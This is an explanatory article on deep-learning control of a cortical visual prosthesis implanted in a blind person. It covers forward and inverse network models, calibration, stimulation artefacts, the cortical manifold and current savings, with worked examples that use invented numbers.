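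Receptive fields grow wider away from the centre of gaze. Fine and Boynton use measurements from a macaque to set their size:

*σ* = 0.16 + 0.08*E*

Here *σ* is the spread of the field along its longer axis and *E* is the field's distance from the centre of gaze, both in degrees. The spread is 0.16 degrees at the centre of gaze and 0.96 degrees ten degrees away. A smaller electrode does not change these values. In the simulations, shrinking the stimulated patch below a radius of about half a millimetre did little to sharpen the phosphene and could even make it harder to interpret, because neighbouring neurons tend to respond to edges at similar angles, and exciting only a few of them produces a stretched or irregular shape.

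Sighted people can see details much finer than a receptive field because, according to Fine and Boynton, the brain works out those details from the pattern of activity across many neurons with different receptive fields. To produce one sharp point of light, an implant would have to stimulate hundreds or thousands of neurons in the right way, but an ordinary electrode excites whatever neurons are within reach.

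The model fits existing human data fairly well. Its predictions of threshold, brightness and size correlated with volunteers' reports at between 0.77 and 0.83, after adjustment for each electrode's sensitivity. However, most of those data came from surface electrodes, and the model's conclusions about very small electrodes rest mainly on informal observations. The Elche volunteer also sometimes saw two phosphenes from electrodes 0.4 millimetres apart, although the model suggests that people usually can't distinguish electrodes that close together.

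The limit also depends on the kind of device. Fine and Boynton accept that one able to select neurons with very small receptive fields could give sharper vision. Their argument is strongest against the claim that adding more of the same electrodes will be enough to sharpen vision.

Fine and Boynton infer from the model that the main difficulty with letters may instead be that the brain fails to group the phosphenes into a shape. The model leaves out electrical interactions between electrodes, yet its images of letters were still hard to read when all the phosphenes appeared together. They were readable when the phosphenes appeared in sequence. Fine and Boynton judged the images by eye, and they expect that interactions matter as well. The model cannot explain the run of ten identical trains, because the same settings always produce the same image.

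### The cost of calibrating by hand

Researchers usually deal with the differences between electrodes by asking the user. To find a threshold, Fernández and colleagues started at one microamp and doubled the current until the woman saw a phosphene. They then kept halving the range until she had seen two phosphenes in a row at the same current. Testing all 96 electrodes took 20 to 30 minutes, and the team had to repeat it periodically.

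This gave them only the thresholds. To locate the phosphenes, they held 18 mapping sessions over the six months, in which she marked each position on the tablet. Tracing also requires this work, since Beauchamp and colleagues had to find a suitable current for each electrode and map its phosphene before they could design a letter.

Interactions between electrodes greatly increase the amount of testing needed. An array of 96 electrodes has 4,560 possible pairs, and showing each pair ten times, at one train every four seconds, would take about 51 hours. Testing the more than 3.3 million possible groups of four in the same way, at only one current level, would take over four years without a break, and by then the thresholds would have changed.

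Fernández and colleagues say that designers should try to minimise or eliminate recalibration. An array that records the response to each pulse could allow some recalibration without asking the user anything, if the recordings reliably indicate what the user sees.

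## How the network predicts the brain's response

Since researchers cannot test every combination of 96 electrodes, the team behind the *Neuron* study used a forward model to estimate what the untested ones would do. This is a deep network that learns from several thousand recorded responses. The calculation runs forward from cause to effect, starting with the current and ending with the activity it produces. Schematically:

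*r̂* = *f*(*s*, *b*)

The stimulation pattern *s* is a list of currents, one for each electrode, with a zero for every electrode that stays off. The resting activity *b* is the activity the array records immediately before the stimulation. The network *f* uses these two inputs to calculate *r̂*, the evoked response it predicts for that one trial. The array then records the actual response, *r*.

A deep network calculates this in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a set of weights, adds up the results and applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum, such as one that turns negative sums into zero. The output of one layer becomes the input of the next, and the last layer gives the prediction.

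### Learning from recorded trials

Training means adjusting the weights until the predictions come close to the recordings. A program runs the network on trials whose outcome is already known and measures the gap between *r̂* and *r*. A common measure is the mean squared error:

*L* = (1/*N*) Σ ‖*r*ᵢ − *f*(*s*ᵢ, *b*ᵢ)‖²

Here *N* is the number of trials, *i* labels each trial, and the squared double bars mean the sum of the squared differences across all the recorded values. The program calculates how *L* would change if each weight changed slightly, then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers *L*, and repeats this many times. The *Neuron* abstract does not specify the study's own error measure.

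DeepTech's *仿生眼迎来AI时刻* (2026), a Chinese press report on the study, gives figures that UC Santa Barbara's accounts omit. On 26 days over about four months, the team recorded responses to 5,818 random stimulation patterns and 484 structured ones that used several electrodes. The network has about 1.2 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), or roughly 190 for every stimulation. Each stimulation produces readings from many electrodes, so there is more data per parameter than this ratio suggests. But a network of this size could still memorise much of its training data, so only its accuracy on trials that the researchers kept out of training shows how well it predicts new responses.

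Random patterns help separate the electrodes' effects. If electrodes 12 and 13 were always active together, the network could not learn which one caused a response. Tolle, Balsells-Rodas and colleagues (2026) found a related benefit in simulations, reported in *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models*. Their models recovered the workings of a simulated system better when the pulses varied in strength and came at irregular times. Pulses of one strength at regular intervals gave the worst results.

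DeepTech and the university accounts do not describe the number or type of layers in the network, or how the researchers split the trials between training and testing. The split matters because responses drift. If the test trials came from the same days as the training trials, good accuracy would show that the network could predict other responses from those days, but not that it would work the following week.

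### One pattern, two resting states

A small example with invented numbers shows what the resting activity contributes. Suppose there are two stimulating electrodes, A and B, and one recording electrode, and that training has produced this rule:

*r̂* = 2 × max(0, 0.2*s*ₐ + 0.1*s*ᵦ + *b* − 10)

The currents through A and B, *s*ₐ and *s*ᵦ, are in microamps. The resting activity *b* is a score for how active the nearby neurons were just before stimulation, and *r̂* is the predicted number of extra spikes, or action potentials, at the recording electrode. The "max" sets the result to zero whenever the sum in the brackets is negative, which is a crude version of a neuron's firing threshold.

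With 30 microamps through A and 40 through B, the currents contribute 6 and 4 to the sum. If the cortex is quiet, with *b* at 1, the total is 11, just above the threshold of 10, and the model predicts 2 spikes. If the cortex is more active, with *b* at 4, the total is 14 and the model predicts 8.

| Stimulation (invented numbers) | Quiet cortex, *b* = 1 | Active cortex, *b* = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A alone, 30 microamps | 0 spikes | 0 spikes |
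| B alone, 40 microamps | 0 spikes | 0 spikes |
| A and B together | 2 spikes | 8 spikes |

The table also shows that the electrodes interact. Neither produces a response alone, so adding up the results of testing each one separately would predict no response from the pair.

If the array recorded 6 spikes in the active state instead of the predicted 8, the squared error would be 4. A training step could lower A's weight from 0.2 to 0.18, which would bring the prediction down to 6.8 and the squared error to 0.64. Real training adjusts all the weights together over many trials, because a change that improves one prediction can worsen another.

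### Why single trials matter

If the invented cortex spent half its time in each state, its average response to the pattern would be 5 spikes. A model that always predicted 5 would be right on average but wrong by 3 on every trial. A prosthesis user sees the result of each stimulation, not the average, so such a model would be a poor basis for a prosthesis. The preprint of *Deep learning-based control of electrically evoked activity in human visual cortex* describes a network trained to predict single-trial responses instead.

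Single trials are also much harder to predict. In *Temporal Basis Function Models for Closed-Loop Neural Stimulation*, Bryan, Schwock and colleagues (2025) built a forward model from 40 recording sessions with two macaques. The animals' neurons were genetically modified to respond to light, and the researchers stimulated them with light pulses instead of electric current. The model used 20 milliseconds of activity before stimulation to predict the next 164 milliseconds. The researchers scored it with *R*², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the mean. On later trials in each session, which they had kept out of training, the model scored 0.88 for the average response but only 0.46 for single trials. Predicting only 40 milliseconds ahead raised the single-trial score to 0.79.

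When Bryan and colleagues replaced the activity from before the stimulation with an identical dummy input on every trial, the single-trial score fell from 0.46 to 0.006. This comparison overstates the value of including resting activity. The stimulation never varied within a session, so without the prior activity the model had nothing to distinguish one trial from another. The *Neuron* network also receives a stimulation pattern that changes from trial to trial, so removing the resting activity would probably lower its score much less.

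The fall in accuracy also has two possible explanations, as Bryan and colleagues point out. Brain activity tends to resemble what it was a moment before, so knowing the recent activity helps with prediction even if stimulation always has the same effect. Or the effect may depend on the state of the brain. To test the second possibility, they compared stimulated trials with unstimulated ones that started from the same level of activity. The size of the stimulation's effect depended on the starting level on 97.4 per cent of channels.

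Yun, Mishler and colleagues (2023) report similar evidence for electric current in *Responses of Cortical Neurons to Intracortical Microstimulation in Awake Primates*. They stimulated the motor cortex of three macaques through Utah arrays and found that the chance of a pulse making a neuron fire depended on the neuron's spontaneous activity.

Resting activity could also help the *Neuron* network correct for slow drift. The data came from 26 different days, and the neurons within reach of an electrode can change as the tissue shifts. The network might partly be using the resting recording to identify the day and adjust for these changes, without tracking the cortex from moment to moment. Either use would help in a prosthesis, but a correction for drift would need only occasional updates, while adapting to the state of the cortex requires a new recording before every stimulation. The study's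 abstracts and the press accounts do not separate the two effects.

The Elche group had earlier proposed a simpler use of the activity before a pulse. In *Toward a personalized closed-loop stimulation of the visual cortex*, Grani, Soto-Sánchez and colleagues (2022) suggested waiting for a favourable point in the slow voltage waves around the electrodes, when less current might be enough to produce a phosphene. These waves repeat about ten times a second, and a device that waited for that point could stimulate only once per cycle. A forward model avoids the wait because it can predict the response from whatever state the cortex is in.

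None of the accounts gives the forward model's accuracy on single trials or shows how much less accurate it is without the resting activity. The evidence that its predictions were useful is indirect and comes from the success of the patterns the researchers chose with its help.

### What adding up single electrodes misses

The simplest alternative to a deep network would be to measure each electrode's effect once and add the effects together. This would need only 96 sets of measurements, but it would fail whenever one electrode changes another's effect. Experiments on the retina, where researchers can record from individual cells, show how this happens.

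*Learning Biophysical Models of Large-Scale Multineuronal Data to Enable Precise Neurostimulation* (2026) describes two ways that currents from two electrodes can interact in a retinal ganglion cell. If the electrodes lie near the same point on the cell's axon, their currents roughly add up, so two currents that are each too weak alone can together make the cell fire. If the electrodes lie at well-separated points, the cell fires only when at least one current is strong enough by itself. Adding up the cell's responses to each electrode alone therefore misses the spike from two weak currents at one point, and predicts two spikes when two strong currents at separate points may produce only one.

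Even currents that add up perfectly do not produce responses that do. *Leveraging current steering and the biophysics of spike generation* expresses the simple case for three electrodes as follows:

*p* = *σ*(*w*₀ + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *w*₃*x*₃)

An S-shaped function *σ* converts a weighted sum of the three currents *x* into the probability *p* of a spike. Extra current has almost no effect when the sum is far below the threshold, or when it is so far above that the cell is already firing. In 22 tests on 65 retinal neurons from humans and macaques, some cells followed this rule and others departed from it, so even a model with a threshold does not cover every case. The cortex is more complicated because its neurons also excite and inhibit one another.

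A nonlinear network can represent such effects, but it still has to learn them from limited data. Tolle and colleagues compared linear and nonlinear models on recordings from a macaque's prefrontal cortex, using 96 electrodes and 12 stimulation sites. The nonlinear model was better at predicting later activity from the activity before stimulation, and its advantage was largest on trials with stimulation. They also tested the models on recordings from one person with epilepsy, including ten trials at a site they had left out of training. On those trials, the nonlinear model's predictions correlated with the recordings at 0.71 and the linear model's at 0.37. But the new site was only 3.5 millimetres from one used in training, and Tolle and colleagues call the test a proof of concept.

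Bryan and colleagues' fairly simple model outperformed a more complex recurrent network, which carries information from one time step to the next, in 34 of 40 sessions. This gives some reason for caution about complex models. They suspect that the larger network was hard to train and had too little data. But their stimulation sites stayed fixed during each session, so the larger network had no changing combinations of sites to learn. The problem in the *Neuron* study was better suited to a large network, though the study's abstract does not report how much worse a simpler forward model would have predicted the same responses.

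### When the array records its own current

A forward model's accuracy is limited by the recordings it learns from, and an array that both stimulates and records contaminates its own data. Current from one electrode spreads through the tissue to the others, which pick it up as a stimulation artefact, a signal produced by the equipment and not by neurons. *Advances in large-scale electrophysiology with high-density microelectrode arrays* reports that stimulation signals are usually in millivolts, while neural signals are in microvolts, a thousand times smaller. A large artefact can overload the recording amplifiers and stop nearby electrodes from detecting anything for tens of milliseconds.

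The artefact from each pulse lasts long enough to hide much of the response. In the monkeys studied by Yun and colleagues, a pulse evoked spikes within 12 milliseconds, typically followed by up to 150 milliseconds of inhibition. A recording that begins too late could therefore miss the excitation and show only the inhibition. Trains of pulses make this worse. In the first Elche volunteer's usual trains, a pulse came about every 3.3 milliseconds, so the next artefact arrived before the response to the previous pulse was over.

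*Energy-Efficient Integrated Circuit Solutions Toward Miniaturized Closed-Loop Neural Interface Systems* describes several ways to remove the artefact, including filtering out its frequencies, subtracting a template of its usual shape, and separating the recording into components and discarding those that come from the stimulation. Filtering is difficult because neural signals can share the artefact's frequencies. According to Grani and colleagues, none of these methods works once the amplifiers have overloaded. Researchers may then have to use blanking, which means switching off the recording or discarding the data while current flows. They can fill the gap with an estimate but cannot recover the spikes that occurred in it. Joseph, Mottaghi and colleagues (2018), in *When the Ostrich-Algorithm Fails*, warn that blanking can lose a significant number of spikes.

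Artefacts are a particular problem for a network because they are so easy to predict. They depend almost entirely on the current, so a network could reach high accuracy by learning how electricity spreads from needle to needle, without learning anything about the cortex. Grani and colleagues suggest distinguishing artefacts from activity linked to perception by how each changes with the current. An artefact should grow in proportion to the current from the start, while activity linked to perception should begin to rise only once the current reaches the threshold for a phosphene. Leaving the stimulated channels out of the data, as Tolle and colleagues did, removes the worst contamination, but it also discards more data when a pattern uses more electrodes.

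Antonio Lozano belongs to the Elche group but did not work on its *Science Advances* study. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Electrodes capable of evoking vision and adapting in real time are implanted* (2025), he lists artefacts among that study's difficulties and praises its signal processing. The accounts of the *Neuron* study do not describe how the team removed artefacts, or whether the predicted response included the stimulated electrodes. The *Neuron* recordings were probably not mostly artefact, because they predicted the man's reports better than the stimulation settings did, and an artefact that follows from the settings should add no information to them.

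### Image-recognition networks and a blind person's V1

Two years before the *Neuron* paper, several of the same researchers had compared neural networks with a blind person's visual cortex in a different way. *Beyond Sight* (Granley, Pogoncheff and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the internal activity of 69 image-processing networks built by others resembled activity in V1. For such comparisons, researchers normally show the same picture to a network and to a sighted animal or person. Since the blind participant could not see a picture, the researchers gave the networks drawings of the participant's phosphenes.

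The participant had a 96-channel array in his right V1. On each of 90 trials, the researchers stimulated one of three electrodes for 167 milliseconds. He held the phosphene in memory for three to five seconds and then, at a tone, imagined it as vividly as possible. After every ten trials with an electrode, he described and drew what had appeared, and a sighted researcher refined each of the nine resulting drawings in discussion with him.

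Granley and colleagues then used linear regression to predict the activity at each recording site from each network's response to the drawings. During stimulation, the networks predicted five of six measures of neural activity better than a baseline calculated from the drawings alone. For the best-predicted measure, predictions from ResNet-50, a widely used image-recognition network, had an average correlation of 0.518 with the recorded activity. Networks that were better at recognising photographs, or at predicting activity in the visual areas of sighted primates, also tended to predict the blind participant's neural activity better. While the participant was imagining the phosphene, the networks beat the baseline on only one of the six measures.

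The result suggests that V1 in a blind person may still process an evoked phosphene somewhat as it would process an image, but the evidence is thin. To test each prediction, Granley and colleagues left out one electrode's trials from one day but kept its trials from other days, so the regression may have succeeded partly because it had already been fitted to that electrode's responses. The strongest correlations also came from the first 200 milliseconds, when current was flowing most of the time. The researchers blanked the recording during the pulses and filled the gaps by interpolation, but any remaining artefact would have differed between electrodes, as the drawings did, and so could have contributed to the correlations. After the stimulation ended, the measures of spiking no longer correlated significantly with ResNet-50, though three slower signals did.

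*Beyond Sight* adds little to the forward model. Its networks predicted the response from what the participant had seen, and received neither the stimulation pattern nor the resting activity. They could not predict the response to a new pattern of current until someone had delivered it and the participant had drawn the result.

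## How a target response becomes a stimulation pattern

The forward model predicts the response to a given pattern of current, but a prosthesis has to find the currents that will produce a target response. *Deep learning-based control of electrically evoked activity in human visual cortex* describes two ways of doing this. A gradient-based optimizer starts with a trial pattern and improves it step by step, using the forward model's predictions. An inverse network computes a pattern from the target response in a single pass.

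Neither method can simply run the forward model backwards. In a given resting state, the model predicts one response to each stimulation pattern, but several patterns may share the same predicted response, and some responses may be impossible to produce with any pattern.

### Searching step by step

The optimizer needs a score to reduce. The study's abstract does not give the one the researchers used, but a common form, shown here as an illustration, is:

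*J*(*s*) = ‖*f*(*s*, *b*) − *t*‖² + *λ* Σ *s*ₑ

The first term is the squared distance between the predicted response *f*(*s*, *b*) and the target response *t*. The second is an optional penalty, *λ* times the sum of the currents *s*ₑ through all the electrodes. If *λ* is zero, only accuracy counts. A larger *λ* favors patterns that use less current, even if they are somewhat less accurate. Johnsen, Lai and colleagues use a similar score in *Feasible closed-loop stimulation for neural latent dynamics control* (2026) to steer simulated networks of neurons with light, but their penalty uses squared inputs. They also cap the strength of each input, as any real implant would have to.

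The search uses much the same calculation as training does, except that the weights stay fixed and the program adjusts the currents:

*s*(new) = *s* − *η*∇*J*

The gradient ∇*J* lists how fast *J* would rise with each current, and *η* sets the size of the step.

The earlier invented rule for electrodes A and B can illustrate two steps. In the active cortex, 30 microamps through A and 40 through B gave a prediction of 8 spikes. Suppose the target is 5, with no penalty on current. Above the threshold, each extra microamp adds 0.4 spikes through A or 0.2 through B. The prediction is 3 spikes too high, so the gradient is 2 × 3 × 0.4 = 2.4 for A and 2 × 3 × 0.2 = 1.2 for B. With a step size of 1.25, the first step lowers A by 3 microamps and B by 1.5.

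| Invented numbers, target of 5 spikes | A (microamps) | B (microamps) | Predicted spikes | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30 | 40 | 8 | 9 |
| After one step | 27 | 38.5 | 6.5 | 2.25 |
| After two steps | 25.5 | 37.75 | 5.75 | 0.56 |

Each step halves the gap. Further steps would approach 24 microamps through A and 37 through B, a total of 61. But A is twice as effective as B, so 42.5 microamps through A alone would give the same prediction. A penalty on current would move the search toward that pattern. With *λ* at 0.08, the best pattern is 42.25 microamps through A and nothing through B, which gives a predicted response of 4.9 spikes, slightly short of the target.

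In the quiet cortex, the predicted response to the same starting pattern is only 2 spikes, so the first step has to raise both currents instead. The same target can therefore require different patterns at different moments. According to the preprint's abstract, both of the study's methods adapted the stimulation to the resting activity.

A search like this can also get stuck. If it began in the quiet cortex with 30 microamps through A alone, the prediction would be zero and stay zero after any small change in current. The gradient would then be zero, so the search would never change the currents. Repeating the search from several different starting patterns reduces the risk but takes more computing.

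Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo at MIT had already used gradient search to control activity in living brains, though with pictures instead of current (*Neural Population Control via Deep ANN Image Synthesis*, 2018). They used Utah arrays to record from V4, a later visual area than V1, in two macaques, and fitted an image-recognition network to the responses. Starting from random noise, they changed an image's pixels over 700 gradient steps to raise the predicted response at one chosen recording site. They showed the monkeys up to five such images for each site. At 41 of 62 sites, at least one image produced more firing than any of 640 naturalistic images had.

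A pattern may score well because the forward model is wrong about it. A search tends to find such errors because it looks for extreme predictions and often ends up with stimuli unlike those in the training data. In the MIT group's later study, *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis* (Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo, 2019), the models were nearly 90 per cent accurate for natural images but only about 54 per cent accurate for synthetic ones, according to Neuroscience News' *Artificial neural networks can be used to drive brain activity*. The Elche network learned mostly from random patterns, which should have covered the possibilities more evenly than photographs do. They were still a tiny fraction of the possible patterns, so the researchers could not trust a predicted match until they had delivered the pattern and recorded the response.

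### An answer in one pass

A search takes time, and meanwhile the resting activity it started from goes out of date. An inverse network does most of the work in advance, during training, and afterwards needs only one calculation for each target:

*s* = *g*(*t*, *b*)

Here *g* is the inverse network, *t* is the target response and *b* is the resting activity.

Training the network to predict stimulation patterns from recorded responses, the obvious approach, can fail when several patterns produce the same response. Suppose a cell fires whenever either of two electrodes carries a strong current. The training data would contain both patterns, and a network that minimised its squared error would output their average, a half-strength current through each electrode, which might not make the cell fire.

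Jacob Granley, one of the *Neuron* study's first authors, had earlier worked on a method that avoids this. In *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization for Deep Stimulus Encoding in Visual Prostheses* (2023), Granley, Fauvel and colleagues connected an inverse network to a fixed forward model. The inverse network produced a stimulus, and the forward model predicted its effect. Training changed only the inverse network's weights to bring that effect closer to the target, so any stimulus predicted to produce the target effect counted as correct. According to the preprint's abstract, the Elche team used the forward model in both of its control methods, which would fit this kind of training, but the abstract does not describe how the inverse network learned.

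Granley and colleagues tested their method on simulated patients with retinal implants. The network set the frequency, strength and duration of the pulses for 225 electrodes in less than five milliseconds on an ordinary processor. The targets were handwritten digits, and a separate program recognised 95.6 per cent of the predicted percepts, compared with 51 per cent with the simpler encoding that existing retinal implants use.

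Those scores were calculated as if the forward model described the patient perfectly. Granley and colleagues warn that an inverse network might learn to exploit the forward model's errors and produce stimuli that fail in real people. So they had simulated patients choose repeatedly between pairs of percepts, and used the choices to adjust 13 settings that described each patient. This method still beat the simpler alternatives when the assumed thresholds were wrong by up to 300 per cent, although it did slightly worse than with correct thresholds.

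An inverse network uses the same weights for every target, whereas an optimizer can keep refining the stimulation pattern for each one. This is presumably why the *Neuron* abstract recommends the network for real-time use and the optimizer for precision. A device could also combine them by running the optimizer for a few steps from the network's output.

### From isolated retinas to a living cortex

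In *Precise control of neural activity using dynamically optimized electrical stimulation*, Shah, Phillips and colleagues (2024) mostly avoided having to predict the effects of combinations by building responses from single-electrode pulses. They placed isolated retinas from macaques and rats on an array of 512 electrodes and measured how often each cell fired when one electrode sent a pulse at one of 40 strengths. A program then chose pulses one at a time, each time picking the one that would bring an image reconstructed from the cells' spikes closest to a target image. Planning only one pulse ahead made the program fast enough for real-time use.

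The method assumes that the brain adds up spikes over tens of milliseconds, so pulses a tenth of a millisecond apart have much the same effect on vision as simultaneous ones. It also requires the pulses to act independently, which is harder to achieve in the cortex because a pulse there can cause long inhibition.

Shah and colleagues calculated most of their results from firing probabilities they had measured. When they delivered the chosen sequences to rat retinas, with pulses three milliseconds apart, the reconstructed images kept much of the targets' structure but were less accurate than predicted. The tissue may have changed during the experiment, or the pulses may not have been independent after all.

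| Work | What the researchers controlled | How | Tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bashivan and colleagues (2019) | Firing at chosen sites in V4 | Pictures | Visual cortex of living macaques |
| Granley and colleagues (2023) | Predicted percepts | Simulated current through many electrodes | None (simulated patients) |
| Shah and colleagues (2024) | Spikes in retinal ganglion cells | Current, mostly through one electrode at a time | Isolated macaque and rat retinas |
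| *Neuron* study (2026) | Recorded population responses | Current through several electrodes together | Visual cortex of a living blind man |

Pictures reach V4 through the eye and the earlier visual areas, a route that a blind person's implant cannot use. The retinal experiments applied current to cells, but those cells do not excite and inhibit one another as cortical neurons do. The method in the *Neuron* study had to work in a living cortex with electrodes that interact.

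### The test in the participant

According to the *Neuron* abstract, both methods came closer to the target responses in the man's visual cortex than conventional methods did. The preprint's abstract describes the improvement in control as significant, which normally means it was too large to attribute to chance but doesn't specify how large it was.

The published summaries give no accuracy figures for either method, so they do not show how much accuracy a device would lose by using the faster inverse network. They also do not name the conventional methods, which Herrick calls only "the other approaches".

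If the researchers compared their methods with settings calibrated one electrode at a time, the result would mainly confirm that electrodes interact. A stricter comparison would be with a method that searches the thousands of recorded trials for the response closest to the target and repeats the pattern that produced it. This method uses all the same data but no network, so outperforming it would show that the network had learned something about patterns nobody had tried.

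Even so, the result is stronger evidence than a good score in simulation, because the responses came from the man's cortex and not from the forward model. A search that had merely exploited the model's errors would have done badly. But if any stimulation artefact was left in the recordings, it would have made the targets easier for the network-based methods to hit.

### Targets that no pattern can reach

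The *Neuron* abstract also reports that the responses the researchers could achieve lie on the "intrinsic low-dimensional manifold of cortical activity". Each response consists of one number for each of 96 electrodes, so it is a point in a 96-dimensional space. Neurons that influence one another tend to become more or less active together, so these points lie close to a surface with far fewer dimensions, the manifold. Johnsen and colleagues draw a simple version as a flat plane in three-dimensional space.

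An example with two recording sites shows why this makes some targets impossible to produce. Suppose the neurons at the two sites are so closely connected that both sites always produce the same number of extra spikes. On a graph with each site's extra spikes on one axis, every possible response lies on the diagonal. A target of 10 extra spikes at one site and none at the other is well off the diagonal. The closest possible response is 5 extra spikes at each site, and even a better search could not find a closer one.

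Animal evidence makes it plausible that the cortex's own connections set such a limit. In *Predicting the effect of micro-stimulation on macaque prefrontal activity*, Nejatbakhsh, Fumarola and colleagues (2024) used the spontaneous activity of neurons in an alert monkey to predict how stimulating single sites would affect those neurons. If evoked activity spreads along the same routes as spontaneous activity, it should tend to form the same joint patterns.

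Some targets were unreachable when the MIT group tried to activate one V4 site while keeping all the others at baseline. For 21 of the 62 sites, the search found no suitable image even in the model, so the group had none to test in the monkeys. Many sites responded to overlapping parts of the visual field, and a picture that excites one often excites its neighbours. The group did push single sites beyond their natural maximum, which is consistent with the *Neuron* finding because a manifold restricts which combinations of activity can occur, and an unusually strong version of a familiar combination may still lie on it.

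It is less clear how much of the limit in Elche came from the man's cortex and how much from the implant. Each electrode excites many neurons and can pick up signals from several, which would also make the recorded responses look simpler than the underlying activity. The researchers attribute the limit to the cortex by using the word "intrinsic", but the abstract does not explain how they separated the two causes or how many dimensions they found. The preprint's abstract does not mention a manifold.

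Johnsen and colleagues expect that keeping activity on the full manifold would require control of individual neurons. This seems to conflict with the *Neuron* finding, since a Utah array is far too coarse to control individual neurons. Both could be right if individual neurons depart from their usual patterns in ways that 96 electrodes cannot detect.

The source of the limit matters because a finer implant could overcome a limit in the hardware but not one in the cortex. In their retinal experiments, Shah and colleagues separated the limits of the method from those of the hardware. Their step-by-step choices came within 10 per cent of the best possible result with single-electrode pulses, but the gap between their results and perfect control of every cell was more than 40 per cent. A better search would therefore have helped little. They suggest adding patterns that use several electrodes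 at once, which the Elche team's methods provide.

The manifold also affects what the control result shows. Stimulation can reproduce a response that the array has already recorded, at least when the cortex is in a similar state, but it may not be able to produce one that a researcher makes up. The university accounts and the abstracts do not specify which kind of target the team used. If the targets came from earlier recordings, the test was a fair measure of the two methods, but it did not show that they could produce whatever response a future prosthesis might need.

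### How closed the loop is

UC Santa Barbara announced the study under the headline that AI had "closed the loop" on a vision implant. The study is closed-loop in the broad sense, because the choice of pattern depended on the resting activity, but this adjustment happened before stimulation began. None of the accounts describes any correction during stimulation, or any change to the next pattern when a response missed its target. Engineers call this feedforward control.

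Researchers use "closed-loop" to mean different things. Kohitij Kar of the MIT group, quoted in Neuroscience News, uses it for the exchange between models and experiments, in which each helps to test the other. Shah and colleagues use it for a real-time system that records and analyses the result of every pulse before choosing the next. They describe their own method as open-loop after the initial calibration. Universidad Miguel Hernández, by contrast, describes the Elche group's earlier implant as adjusting itself continuously.

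Johnsen and colleagues use the strictest definition of closed-loop control. They class a method as open-loop if it calculates the stimulation once per trial, even when it starts from an estimate of the network's current state. They note that other studies call such methods closed-loop. By their definition, the *Neuron* study's control was open-loop.

In their simulations, a controller that recalculated every 10 milliseconds reduced the error by about 66 per cent compared with no stimulation, using the best split of 100 channels between stimulating and recording. Planning once per trial reduced it by about 20 per cent at best. However, each trial lasted 1.11 seconds, which gave small prediction errors time to grow. The first Elche volunteer usually received trains lasting only a sixth of a second, so correction during the train would probably have helped less.

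It would also be hard to do with electric current, because the artefacts from such closely spaced pulses can hide the response until the train is over. Calculation time is another obstacle. When Johnsen and colleagues included it in their simulations, stimulation channels beyond about the first 100 added almost no benefit. They suggest that fast neural networks could reduce the delay. That may be a better use for an inverse network than choosing a single pattern in advance.

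Correcting between stimulations should be easier, because the device can wait for the artefact to pass. In *OMiSO*, Minai, Soldado-Magraner and colleagues (2025) propose a method that accounts for the brain's state before stimulation and keeps updating the stimulation settings as the brain's responses change. Herrick suggests that adjusting to the resting activity could by itself help a prosthesis stay reliable from day to day. This adjustment should work for changes that resemble those in the training data. But if scar tissue later weakened the effect of an electrode's current without much altering the resting activity, the forward model would keep predicting the old response. The device could detect the error only by comparing its predictions with the responses it recorded afterwards.

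## Why less current matters

*Deep learning-based control of electrically evoked activity in human visual cortex* reports that both network-based methods, the inverse network and the gradient-based optimizer, came closer to their targets than the conventional methods did and needed less current. Neither the study's abstract nor UC Santa Barbara says how much less, or whether the researchers counted the current through each electrode or the total through all of them. The two can change in opposite directions, as they did for groups of four electrodes in the first CORTIVIS volunteer.

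Accuracy improved as current fell, although using less current usually reduces accuracy somewhat. The conventional patterns were therefore probably sending current through electrodes that did little to produce the target response or that interfered with it.

### How a model might save current

The published summaries do not explain why less current was needed, and the team may not have tested the possible causes separately. One is the choice of electrodes. Some of the first volunteer's electrodes needed far less current than others, so a method that favoured those over less sensitive neighbours could reduce the current considerably.

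Neighbouring electrodes also need less current each when they are switched on together. At the first volunteer's mean threshold of 66.8 microamps, four electrodes calibrated one at a time would use 267 microamps in total. Fernández and colleagues found that groups of four needed only 48 microamps per electrode, or 192 in total. A model that had learned this interaction could use 28 per cent less current than one-at-a-time calibration.

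Spreading current over more electrodes can also waste it. Van der Grinten, de Ruyter van Steveninck and colleagues (2024), in *Towards biologically plausible phosphene simulation*, calculate the useful part of a stimulation current as follows:

*I*(effective) = max(0, *I* − *I*₀ − *B*) × *P* × *f*

Here *I* is the current, *I*₀ is a fixed part that has no effect, and *B* is the drop in the neurons' excitability after earlier stimulation. *P* is the length of one phase of the pulse and *f* is the number of pulses per second. If *I*₀ were 20 microamps (an invented figure) and *B* were zero, 80 microamps through one electrode would leave 60 to excite neurons. Splitting the same current between two electrodes would leave only 20 at each. The simulator treats electrodes as independent by default, so it leaves out the interaction that made groups of four more efficient. Spreading current could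 therefore require more or less of it than concentrating it, depending on the electrodes, and a network could learn which from recordings.

The cortex's state before stimulation could also affect how much current is needed. A fixed setting has to be strong enough to work when the cortex is hard to excite, which makes it stronger than necessary at other times. An adaptive method can use less current when the cortex is easy to excite, though it may need more when it is not. The average saving would depend on how often each state occurs. The researchers could measure how much adapting to the cortex's state contributes by giving the optimizer resting activity from other trials and checking how much of the saving disappeared.

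### From current to charge

Safety limits for stimulation usually refer to charge, which is current multiplied by time. Charge per phase is the amount delivered during one half of a biphasic pulse:

*Q* = *I* × *t*

A current of 66.8 microamps lasting 170 microseconds delivers a charge, *Q*, of about 11.4 nanocoulombs (billionths of a coulomb). This current and duration come from the first CORTIVIS volunteer; the published summaries do not give the 27-year-old's settings. Fernández and colleagues report a slightly lower average charge for the first volunteer, 11.2 nanocoulombs, with a range from 1.2 to 20.4 across electrodes.

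Each pulse lasts 400 microseconds, including a gap of 60 microseconds between its two phases. Her usual train of 50 pulses at 300 per second lasted about 167 milliseconds, and current flowed for a tenth of that time.

A lower current means less charge only if the pulses stay the same length. When Fernández and colleagues lengthened each phase from 170 to 400 or 800 microseconds, the charge needed for a phosphene rose significantly. They had chosen their usual settings to produce reliable phosphenes with as little current as possible. If the *Neuron* team kept those settings for every method, the reduction must have come from the choice of electrodes and currents, and the charge fell in proportion to the current.

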